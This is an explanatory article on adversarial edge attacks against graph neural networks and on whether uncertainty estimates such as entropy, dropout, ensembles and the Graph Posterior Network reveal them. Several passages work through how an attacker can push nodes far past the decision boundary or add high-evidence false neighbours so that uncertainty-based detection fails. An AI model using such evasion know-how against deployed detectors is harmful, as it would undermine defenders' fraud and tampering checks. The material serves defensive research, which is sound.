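# Predictive uncertainty and accuracy in graph neural networks under adversarial attack

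## What are graph neural networks, attacks on them and predictive uncertainty?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that consist of objects and the links between them, such as papers and citations or bank customers and payments. It computes a description of each object (*node*) by combining the node's own features with those of its neighbours. An adversary can therefore change the prediction for a node by adding or removing a few links (*edges*), without changing the node's own data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections to customers with high credit scores to evade a fraud detector.

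A GNN also assigns a probability to each class it predicts. If this probability fell wherever an attack had made the prediction wrong, a defender could use the drop to discount the suspect nodes, raise an alarm or decline to predict. The probability falls under some attacks but not others, and a drop that is useful for one of these purposes may not be useful for another.

### Node classification on a citation graph

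In a citation graph, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has features, typically a record of which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it, and belongs to one subject class, such as neural networks or theory. People have labelled a few of the papers, and a model has to predict the classes of the rest, a task called node classification. Usually, the unlabelled papers are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. Researchers call this setting *transductive*.

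The standard model for the task is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Each of its layers computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Row $v$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the description of node $v$ at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the raw features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ records which nodes share an edge (1 for yes, 0 for no), with an added link from every node to itself. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each node, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. For a single node the formula amounts to

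$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u} \frac{h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\,\tilde d_u}}\right),$$

where the sum runs over $v$ itself and its neighbours, and $\tilde d$ is a node's number of links plus one. A paper with three links has $\tilde d = 4$. It gives weight 1/4 to a neighbour that also has three links, and only 1/20 to a neighbour with 99. Two such layers, the usual depth, let information travel two citations, and a final *softmax* step turns each node's scores into class probabilities that sum to one.

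Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, treats this neighbourhood aggregation as the mechanism that all graph neural networks share. After $k$ rounds, a node's representation includes information from every node within $k$ steps. The averaging helps because linked nodes tend to share a class, a property called *homophily*. Papers mostly cite papers on their own subject, so when a paper's vocabulary is ambiguous, its references are clearer evidence of its subject than its own words. In one comparison, *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports that a two-layer GCN classified 79.8% of nodes correctly, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network without access to the links.

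Most of the experiments on attacks and uncertainty use three citation graphs. Kipf and Welling give these sizes for them:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Features | Share of nodes with training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 | 5.2% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 | 3.6% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 | 0.3% |

Labels are scarce because Kipf and Welling train on only 20 per class, or 60 papers in all of Pubmed. Other studies use different versions of these graphs. Some keep only the largest connected piece, which cuts Citeseer to 2,110 nodes, and some replace Cora with a related graph called Cora-ML (2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges). *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,668 edges for Citeseer. An attacker who may change 5% of the edges therefore gets 237 changes in one version of Citeseer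 and 183 in another, so results from different papers are only roughly comparable.

### What an attacker may do

There are two kinds of attack, distinguished by when they happen. In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes the graph at prediction time, after the model's weights are fixed. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the model learns from corrupted data. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that poisoning is the more realistic threat in the transductive setting, where the model trains on the same graph it has to label.

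The two kinds of attack do their damage at different stages. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) poisoned a quarter of the edges of Cora-ML, then tested weights trained on the clean graph on the poisoned one, and vice versa. With weights from the clean graph, accuracy fell only from 85% to 83% on the poisoned graph. Weights from the poisoned graph classified only about half the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. Poisoning of this sort damages the model during training, so any uncertainty estimate also comes from a damaged model.

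Attacks also differ in target. A *targeted* or local attack aims at one node, while a *global* attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole graph within a single limit on the total number of changes. A local attack is *direct* if the attacker alters the target's own edges or features. Zügner and colleagues call it an *influencer* attack if the attacker can alter only other nodes and so has to affect the target through its neighbourhood.

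The survey by Jin and colleagues distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's weights, the data and the labels. A *gray-box* attacker knows the data and the training labels but not the model, and trains a substitute (a *surrogate*) to attack instead. A *black-box* attacker can see the graph and query the model for outputs, but doesn't know the weights or labels. Knowledge of the defence is separate from these levels, and an attack designed to beat a particular defence is called *adaptive*.

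The attacker's *budget*, usually written $\Delta$, is the maximum number of edges the attacker may flip, meaning add or delete. Feature changes also count towards it if the attack allows them. Budgets differ enough between studies to change the results. Zügner and colleagues allow the target's number of links plus two, so they allow up to five changes for a paper with three citation links. Ngo and colleagues test one to five changes regardless of the number of links.

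### The attacks that recur

Random edge addition is the baseline against which other attacks are compared. The attacker adds edges between unrelated nodes. In Zügner and colleagues' version, the attacker connects the target to randomly chosen nodes from other classes.

DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016) proposed it as a way for a group of people to evade community-detection software by cutting some links inside the group and adding links to outsiders. As an attack on GNNs, it deletes edges only between nodes of the same class and inserts them only between nodes of different classes. This directly reduces homophily, but the attacker needs the true label of every node.

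Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues in 2018, targets a single node. It tries every permitted change to an edge or feature on a simplified GCN, makes the one that moves the node's prediction furthest towards a wrong class, and repeats until it reaches the limit on changes. It rejects changes that would noticeably alter the distribution of edges per node, since those might reveal the attack.

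Mettack, which Zügner and Günnemann introduced a year later, is a global poisoning attack that treats the graph as a setting to tune. It computes the gradient of the loss after training with respect to every possible edge by backpropagating through the training steps. It then flips the edge with the strongest effect, retrains the surrogate, and repeats.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general optimisation method that *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) applied to graph structure. The attack replaces the yes-or-no choice to flip each edge with a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers along the gradient of the attack loss. After each step, it projects them back so that their sum stays within the budget. At the end, it samples a graph using the numbers as the probabilities of flipping each edge.

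PGD needs a number for every pair of nodes, and Pubmed has about 194 million pairs. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) estimates that such an attack takes around 20 GB of memory. It proposes projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a random block of candidate edges, keeps the promising ones and replaces the rest with new candidates. Memory use then grows with the size of the block, which allowed global attacks on graphs of 2.5 million nodes. The 2021 paper concentrates on evasion, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends the method to poisoning.

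In the original Nettack experiments on Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly on the clean graph and 1% after a direct poisoning attack. It classified 67% correctly after an influencer attack, and 61% after random edges were added to nodes in other classes. Global attacks look milder because they spread their budget over thousands of nodes. With 5% of the edges changed, Mettack raised a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%, while DICE raised it to 18.0%. On Citeseer, the same budget made the GCN less accurate than a plain classifier that ignores the links.

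On Cora-ML, about 71% of Mettack's changes insert an edge between nodes of different classes, and another 15% delete an edge within a class. DICE makes only these two kinds of change and knows every true label, yet it does far less damage. Much therefore depends on which edges the attacker picks, and Zügner and Günnemann acknowledge that they could not explain what makes Mettack's choices so destructive.

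Attacks may succeed less often than Nettack's near-total success suggests. When Ngo and colleagues re-ran seven attacks with properly tuned models and more varied targets, changing a single edge at prediction time made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targets on Cora, depending on the attack, compared with 13% for their naive baseline. With five changes, the rates on Cora and Citeseer reached about 70%. Nodes with many links were misclassified much less often, at rates between 5% and 28% even without any defence. This is expected from the GCN formula, because one false neighbour among a hundred contributes little to the sum. Homophily also matters. Nettack was the strongest of the seven attacks on the three citation graphs but the second weakest on two graphs where linked nodes mostly differ in class.

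### Confidence, margin and entropy

For each node, a GNN outputs a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$. The simplest summary is the *confidence*, which is the probability of the predicted class and the largest of these values. The *margin* is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size indicates how far the node is from the decision boundary. Researchers can compute the margin because they have the true labels, but a defender without them must instead use the gap between the two largest probabilities.

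*Entropy* takes in the whole distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for three classes, when all classes are equally likely. For example, if a model predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for a paper in Pubmed, the entropy is $0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150 \approx 0.39$. If it predicts (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for another paper, the entropy is $0.367 + 0.367 + 0.347 \approx 1.08$, close to the maximum.

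Here all the measures give the same ranking of the predictions by certainty, but they don't always. The predictions (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence. The first is less certain when measured by the gap between the top two classes (0.01 against 0.25), but more certain when measured by entropy, which is lower (0.74 against 1.04). If an attacker had moved a paper halfway towards one particular class, its prediction would look like the first, so it is worth checking which measure a study used before drawing conclusions from its result.

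None of these numbers shows why a prediction is uncertain. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Data uncertainty* (aleatoric) comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove it. *Model uncertainty* (epistemic) comes from not knowing which model fits, and more data could reduce it. For example, a paper that covers two subjects creates data uncertainty, while one unlike any of the 60 labelled papers in Pubmed creates model uncertainty. Estimating the two separately takes more than a single probability vector, for instance a comparison of predictions from several models.

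A false edge could be a source of either data uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning*, a survey by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), lists wrong feature values and missing edges among the sources of data uncertainty, which suggests that an inserted citation belongs there too. But the survey places test data that differ in distribution from the training data under epistemic uncertainty, and an evasion attack produces such a difference. Chen and colleagues also note that recent work regards the two-way split as too simple. A defender who monitors only one kind of uncertainty may therefore miss an attack that shows up in the other.

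### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right: among all predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

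$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a network labels ten nodes. It gives five of them confidence 0.9 and gets four of those right, so accuracy in that bin is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. It gives the other five confidence 0.6 and gets two right, so accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. The network is overconfident in both bins, and its ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$.

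### Three uses of uncertainty, and why they come apart

A defender may want to rank predictions by uncertainty, so that a person can check the likely errors or the system can abstain on them. Only the order of the uncertainty values matters for this. A common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. In the ten-node example, treating low confidence as high uncertainty gives an AUROC of 17/24, or about 0.71.

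The defender may instead want calibration, meaning probabilities that match how often predictions are correct, for example to weigh how serious a wrong decision would be against how likely it is. Calibration is a different property from ranking. A network that gives all ten nodes confidence 0.6 and gets six right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for ranking correct predictions above errors (AUROC 0.5). A network that gives 0.99 to its six correct predictions and 0.95 to its four errors ranks them perfectly, but its average confidence is 0.974 against an accuracy of 0.6, so its ECE is 0.374 with bins of width 0.1.

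The defender may instead want to *detect* the attack, that is, to tell nodes whose surroundings someone has tampered with from clean ones. The same uncertainty score can be used for this, but good ranking doesn't guarantee good detection. Suppose an attacker caused only one of the four errors made by the network that ranks perfectly, and the other three are just hard papers. Any threshold low enough to catch the attacked node may also flag three clean ones. Good detection doesn't guarantee good ranking or calibration either. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence of every node it touches from 0.9 to 0.7 and flips half of their predictions, while the clean nodes stay at 0.9. The score then separates attacked nodes from clean ones perfectly, but it can't be used to tell which predictions on the attacked nodes are right, and a confidence of 0.7 overstates their accuracy of one half. Good results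 on one of these tasks are therefore not evidence of good results on the others, and a claim that uncertainty "works" under attack means little unless the task is specified.

The worst case for a defender is a node that the network confidently misclassifies because of an attack, since all three uses fail at once. Attackers have a reason to produce such nodes even if they don't care about stealth. Geisler and colleagues studied which loss a global attack should maximise. The common choice, cross-entropy, wastes much of the budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. It seems better to target correctly classified nodes with a small margin, which should take the fewest edge changes to flip, and to stop targeting each node once it has flipped. In a greedy attack, which commits to one change after another, a loss of this kind increased the attack's strength by more than 200%.

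A loss that ignores nodes once they are misclassified hardly helped with projected gradient descent (PGD). A likely reason is that these nodes no longer contribute to the gradient, so when the projection step trims the changes back to the budget, it tends to undo the edge changes that flipped them, and they return to the correct side of the decision boundary. Geisler and colleagues instead used the hyperbolic tangent of the margin as the loss, which keeps pushing a misclassified node until it is a "safe" distance past the boundary. Such an attack would therefore be likely to flip nodes that the model classifies with low confidence on the clean graph, and it aims to leave them misclassified with high confidence.

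## How is uncertainty measured on a graph?

A GNN computes its uncertainty from the same edges as its prediction, so a false edge can distort both. Most published tests of uncertainty estimators use clean graphs or random noise, so one usually has to work out the effect of a false edge chosen by an attacker from the formulas, then confirm it by experiment.

### Confidence and entropy

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* that confidence and entropy are the most common estimates of uncertainty. Both can be computed directly from the prediction, without changing the model. On clean graphs, GNNs tend to be underconfident, meaning that their accuracy is higher than their confidence.

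A small calculation shows how false edges affect confidence and entropy. Suppose a simplified GNN chooses between two classes by averaging over a paper and its three neighbours. For each of the four, the true class scores 2 higher than the other class. The average gap is therefore 2, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.88 for the true class. An attacker then links the paper to a node of the other class with a gap of −10. The average gap falls to (8 − 10)/5 = −0.4, and the network predicts the wrong class with confidence 0.60. A second such edge lowers the average gap to (8 − 20)/6 = −2. The network still predicts the wrong class, but its confidence is again 0.88 and the entropy is the same as before the attack.

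So an added edge should make a node look uncertain only while the node is near the decision boundary. If the attacker can push the node further from the boundary, it no longer looks uncertain.

A GNN's confidence can separate errors from correct predictions on a clean graph and still be misleading when node features are noisy. Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, tested APPNP, a GNN that classifies each node from its own features and then spreads the results along the edges. On the clean Cora-ML graph, its confidence was usually lower for errors than for correct predictions (AUROC 0.84). They then replaced the features of some nodes with Gaussian noise and used confidence to tell the noisy version of a node from the original. The AUROC was 0.16, where random guessing would give 0.5, so the network was usually more confident about the noisy version. This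 test changed features rather than edges.

### Two ways to split the uncertainty

To separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, one needs predictions from several plausible sets of weights $\theta$ instead of one.

Take a single class, and let $Y$ be 1 if the node belongs to it and 0 otherwise. With weights $\theta$, the model gives the class probability $p_\theta$. The law of total variance, conditioned on the weights, states that

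$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\right) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)]$ is the data uncertainty, the randomness that would remain on average if we knew the weights. The term $\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)$ is the model uncertainty, which measures how much the probability varies across sets of weights.

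Entropy allows a similar split over all classes at once. If $\bar p$ is the average of the predicted distributions, then

$$H(\bar p) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(p_\theta)\right] + I(Y;\theta).$$

The expected entropy $\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$ is the data uncertainty. The *mutual information* $I(Y;\theta)$ is the model uncertainty, or how much we would learn about the label from knowing the right weights. In practice, we compute it by subtracting the expected entropy from the total uncertainty.

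The table applies both splits to an ensemble with two members. The variances are for the first class.

| Predictions of the two members | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Expected variance | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.02, 0.98) and (0.02, 0.98) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

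In the top two rows, the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is the same. When both members predict (0.5, 0.5), all the uncertainty is data uncertainty. When one predicts (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each gives all its probability to a different class, so all the uncertainty is model uncertainty. The bottom row shows what an attacker would want if the true class is the first one: both members confidently predict the wrong class, and every uncertainty measure is low.

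Both formulas take the graph as given. They average over weights the model might have had, but not over edges that might be false, so neither has a term for tampering. Wang and colleagues also caution that the subtraction used to separate the two parts is no longer meaningful when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. An attack at prediction time creates such a difference.

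### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen parts of a network to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout, which *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016) proposed, keeps dropout on at prediction time. The network predicts the same node several times, each time with different parts set to zero. The average of these outputs is the final prediction, and their spread estimates the model uncertainty.

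Ordinary dropout removes hidden units and the weights attached to them. On a graph, dropout can also remove *channels*, which are single entries in the nodes' descriptions, or edges. *DropEdge* (2019) removes random edges during training, and doing the same at prediction time gives an uncertainty estimate. *Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling* (2020) learns the dropout rate for each layer.

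The choice of what to drop should matter a lot for a false edge. If the network drops only weights or channels, the false neighbour's message is included in every pass. Some of the message may be missing, but a typical paper on neural networks has many words that indicate its subject, so the rest of the message will usually indicate the same subject. The passes can then predict the same wrong class.

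Dropping edges removes the false edge from some passes. Suppose the network gives the true class probability 0.9 without the false edge and 0.1 with it, and drops half of the edges each time. The predictions from about half the passes then contradict those from the other half. The total entropy is 0.69, the expected entropy is 0.33, and the mutual information is 0.37, a level a defender could notice.

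But the attacker can add more false edges than it needs. If there are five, and any one of them is enough to flip the prediction, only one pass in 32 drops them all, and the mutual information falls to 0.05. This calculation ignores the true edges dropped in the same passes, which would add some disagreement on clean nodes too. Even so, edge dropout looks better suited to finding nodes that depend on a single false edge than nodes with several.

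### Ensembles

Ensemble methods train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. These networks can differ more from one another than repeated passes through a single network with dropout. Wang and colleagues report that GNN ensembles tend to give more accurate predictions and more reliable uncertainty estimates than single models, but that most use the standard method for neural networks without adapting it to graphs.

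An ensemble's model uncertainty can miss an attack because every member uses the same edges. All the members average in the same false neighbour, and if its message is strong enough, they will all switch to the wrong class. The ensemble should show high model uncertainty only when the false edge flips some members but not others. A poisoning attack makes agreement on errors even more likely, because all the members train on the same corrupted graph.

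Repeated prediction is also slower than a single prediction. In Stadler and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, one GCN took 2.6 milliseconds to label the graph, ten passes with dropout took 24.4, and ten ensemble members took 23.2. The ensemble also took ten times as long to train.

### MC-AA

MC-AA varies the input instead of the model. Alarab and Prakoonwit introduced it for ordinary neural networks in a 2021 preprint, and a 2023 paper applied it to GNNs. The method finds the direction in which a small change to a node's input would most increase the model's error, which is the direction an attacker would choose. It then moves the input back and forth along that direction in small steps and measures how much the predictions change. If the steps carry the node across the decision boundary, its uncertainty is high. The 2023 paper tested the method on the Elliptic graph of Bitcoin transactions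 and a graph of GitHub users.

In the earlier example with two false edges, suppose that MC-AA's steps shift the score gap by up to 1 in either direction. After one false edge the gap is −0.4, so the steps move it between −1.4 and 0.6, and the probability of the true class ranges from 0.20 to 0.65. The prediction changes within that range, so the node looks uncertain. After the second edge the gap ranges from −3 to −1, and the probability never gets above 0.27. MC-AA measures how close a node is to the boundary, so it is good at finding attacks that leave a node near it. Like plain confidence, it misses attacks that move a node well past the boundary, because the small steps can't bring the node back across.

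### Noisy features and uncertain links

In *A General Framework for quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic uncertainty*, Munikoti, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) try to represent uncertainty in the data explicitly. They assume that each feature has noise of known variance and that each link between nodes $u$ and $v$ has a known probability $p_{uv}$. The network passes a mean and a variance from layer to layer, whereas an ordinary GNN passes only one value. They use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the model uncertainty, then combine it with the data uncertainty.

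For a layer that averages over $n$ neighbours and has no non-linear function, their result for the variance is

$$v_u^{\text{new}} = \theta_C^2\, v_u + \frac{\theta_A^2}{n^2}\sum_{v} p_{uv}^2\, v_v,$$

where $\theta_C$ is the weight on the node itself and $\theta_A$ the weight on its neighbours.

The neighbours' means don't appear in this formula, so a neighbour from another class adds no variance for being different, however much it shifts the prediction. It may even reduce the variance. If all the neighbours have the same variance $s$ and all links have probability 1, the neighbour term equals $\theta_A^2 s/n$. Adding a fourth neighbour to three then cuts the term by a quarter, whether the new citation is genuine or fake. This happens because the formula treats each neighbour as another measurement of the same quantity, and averaging more measurements normally reduces noise.

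A low $p_{uv}$ for the false edge would weaken its message, but someone would first have to know that the edge is doubtful, and it appears in the data like any other edge. Other models place probability distributions over the nodes' representations or the graph itself, mostly to make predictions more robust.

### Dirichlet models

A Dirichlet model estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. It outputs a distribution over probability vectors, with one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class. One can think of $\alpha_c$ as 1 plus a count of the evidence for class $c$. The sum $\alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$ measures the total evidence, and the predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$.

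With two classes, $\alpha = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = (50, 50)$ both give the prediction (0.5, 0.5). The model has no evidence in the first case, and the mutual information between the label and the unknown probabilities is 0.19. It has plenty of evidence that the classes are equally likely in the second, and the mutual information is 0.005.

Many graph papers use terms from *subjective logic*, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. *Vacuity* is a lack of evidence, measured as $K/\alpha_0$ for $K$ classes, and *dissonance* is conflict between strong pieces of evidence. (The survey by Wang and colleagues swaps these two definitions.) Node diversity, the number of different labels within a few steps of a node, is a rougher measure of such conflict.

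The effect of a false edge is easiest to see in a simple estimator called GKDE, which *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) introduced. For each labelled node, it adds evidence for that node's class, and the amount shrinks with the length $d$ of the shortest path to it:

$$g(d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2}.$$

A labelled paper two steps away from a node adds 0.054 to the evidence for its class, and a direct neighbour adds 0.242. If the only labelled paper near a node is two steps away, a single false link to a labelled paper of another class adds more than four times as much evidence for the wrong class as the first paper adds for the right one.

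Adding an edge can shorten paths but can't lengthen any, so it never reduces the evidence in GKDE. An attack that only adds edges can therefore only lower vacuity or leave it unchanged, and a defender who watches for a rise in vacuity will miss every such attack.

Other Dirichlet models differ in where the evidence comes from. Chen and colleagues trace them back to SocNL, which adds the labels of a node's neighbours directly to the node's counts and so depends on those labels being informative. They also point out that a Dirichlet distribution may be too simple to represent cases such as several separate peaks. For example, no Dirichlet distribution whose counts all start at 1 can represent the ensemble with predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1), because it cannot put its weight on those two extremes and little in between.

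### The Graph Posterior Network

The Graph Posterior Network (GPN) is the most developed Dirichlet model of this sort. Stadler and colleagues start from three axioms about how uncertainty should behave on a graph with homophily:

- A node without neighbours should get a prediction based only on its own features, and the uncertainty should be higher the more those features differ from the training data.
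- If a node's own features make it more certain (in the sense of model uncertainty), its neighbours should become more certain too.
- A node should have higher data uncertainty if its neighbours are individually ambiguous or if they contradict each other.

GPN works in three steps. It uses a small neural network, which sees only the node's own features, to compress them into a short vector $z$. It then estimates how common such vectors are in each class by means of a *normalizing flow*, a flexible density model that reshapes a simple distribution through reversible steps. The density gives the feature evidence

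$$\beta_c^{\text{ft},(v)} \propto \mathbb{P}\left(z^{(v)} \mid c\right).$$

A paper with a strange vocabulary falls in a region of low density and gets little evidence for any class. On Cora-ML, the papers with the least evidence included one whose entire abstract was "Internal Report 97-01".

In the last step GPN passes the evidence along the edges:

$$\beta_c^{\text{agg},(v)} = \sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c^{\text{ft},(u)}, \qquad \alpha_c^{(v)} = 1 + \beta_c^{\text{agg},(v)}.$$

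The weight $\Pi_{vu}$ is a *personalized PageRank* score. It is the share of time that a random walk spends at node $u$ if it starts at $v$ and keeps jumping back to $v$ with a fixed probability. The scores for each $v$ sum to one. Data uncertainty is the entropy of $\alpha/\alpha_0$ (in the experiments, the negative of the confidence), and model uncertainty is $-\alpha_0$. Training minimises

$$\psi\left(\alpha_0\right) - \psi\left(\alpha_y\right) - \lambda\, H\left(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\right)$$

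for each labelled node of class $y$. Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves roughly like a logarithm. The first two terms reward evidence for the right class, and the last one discourages the model from claiming more evidence than it needs.

Stadler and colleagues prove that GPN satisfies the axioms, but the proofs give limited protection against an attacker. The guarantee for unusual features applies when the features are scaled towards infinity, while an attacker on a citation graph adds or removes ordinary words. The guarantee for conflicting neighbours holds only while the original class remains the most probable. Once the wrong class becomes the most probable, more evidence for it reduces the entropy. The axiom that nodes with low uncertainty should make their neighbours less uncertain also applies to neighbours that an attacker chose.

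The third step of GPN also gives some neighbours much more influence than others. In the proof for conflicting neighbours, the aggregated prediction (before the model adds the 1s) is a weighted average of the nodes' own predictions, with weights proportional to $\Pi_{vu}$ times the total feature evidence of $u$. A false neighbour with a lot of evidence can therefore outweigh all the genuine ones together.

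For example, suppose a paper and its three true neighbours each have feature evidence (8, 0), and all four are weighted equally instead of by their PageRank scores.

| False neighbours added | $\alpha$ | Total $\alpha_0$ | Prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 1) | 10 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.33 |
| One with evidence (0, 8) | (7.4, 2.6) | 10 | (0.74, 0.26) | 0.57 |
| Five with evidence (0, 8) | (4.6, 5.4) | 10 | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.69 |
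| One with evidence (0, 80) | (7.4, 17) | 24.4 | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.61 |
| One with evidence (0, 800) | (7.4, 161) | 168.4 | (0.04, 0.96) | 0.18 |

When the false neighbours have as much evidence as the true ones, the entropy rises but the total evidence stays at 10, so the attack is detectable from data uncertainty but not from model uncertainty. When a single false neighbour has a hundred times as much evidence, the prediction is wrong and *both* kinds of uncertainty are lower than before the attack.

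A factor of 100 is plausible. GPN multiplies the densities by a "certainty budget" that grows exponentially with the length of $z$ and is about 600 million for a vector of length 16. The evidence for different nodes may well differ by several orders of magnitude, and the attacker only needs to pick a neighbour with evidence near the top of that range.

Stadler and colleagues' measurements on perturbed graphs match the milder rows of the table. They moved edges at random and also ran DICE, changing up to 99% of the edges. The average data uncertainty rose for all models, while GPN's average model uncertainty stayed constant, which they consider reasonable because the average evidence in a node's neighbourhood stays the same. However, neither perturbation selects edges based on the neighbours' evidence, so the experiments don't cover the dangerous case in the last row. The results are also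 averages over the whole graph, so they don't show whether the misclassified nodes were the uncertain ones.

GPN has one score that a false edge at prediction time can't change, which is the feature evidence before it is passed along edges. This score therefore can't reveal the false edge. GPN still needs the edges to classify accurately. In an ablation on Cora-ML, a version without them classified only 52% of nodes correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

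### How dropout, ensembles and GPN compare in tests

Stadler and colleagues compared these estimators on Cora-ML without attacking the edges. The table gives AUROC values for three tasks: finding errors on the clean graph, finding nodes from classes they left out of training, and finding nodes whose features they replaced with Gaussian noise. Each cell lists the value for data uncertainty first, then the value for model uncertainty.

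| Estimator | Errors | Left-out classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Ensemble of GCNs | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.34 / 0.65 |
| GPN, with evidence from neighbours | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.57 |

Data uncertainty is better than model uncertainty for finding errors with all three estimators, and the more elaborate methods hardly improve on a plain GCN, which also scores 0.81. Discarding data uncertainty as noise and using only model uncertainty would therefore be a mistake. GPN's advantage is in recognising unfamiliar classes.

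GPN handled Gaussian noise better than its poor scores suggest. With help from their neighbours, it classified 82% of the noisy nodes correctly, compared with 18% for dropout and 21% for the ensemble, so it had less reason to be uncertain. From the feature evidence alone, it distinguished noisy nodes from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.00). Under this kind of noise, the neighbours' evidence is reliable, and passing it along edges compensates for the node's corrupted features. A false edge instead makes the neighbours' evidence unreliable while leaving the node's own features intact.

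### Evidence from several distances

A more recent design collects evidence separately at each distance from the node. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, observed that the best distance depends on the class. On Citeseer, one class reached its highest confidence with a two-layer GNN and another with ten layers. Their model, EFGNN, spreads the features one step, two steps and so on, and a shared network turns each version into evidence. EFGNN then adds up the evidence from all distances. With eight steps, it classified 85.2% of test nodes correctly on Cora, compared with 81.8% for a standard GCN.

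EFGNN uses vacuity as its uncertainty $u$. For two distances with vacuities $u_1$ and $u_2$, adding the evidence gives

$$\hat u = \frac{u_1 u_2}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1 u_2},$$

which is never larger than either $u_1$ or $u_2$. Chen, Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it makes sense if each distance contributes independent and honest evidence. Under attack it could hide a conflict. Suppose that the evidence is (8, 0) at one distance and (0, 8) at another. Each has a vacuity of 0.2. Together they give (8, 8), a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and a vacuity of only 0.11. The two sources contradict each other completely, and the model's uncertainty score has nearly halved.

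The conflict would show up as a dissonance of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But EFGNN's training penalises dissonance, which encourages the network to produce one-sided evidence. The evidence from different distances also isn't independent. Features that have spread two steps still contain those of the direct neighbours, so EFGNN can count a single false neighbour once at every distance.

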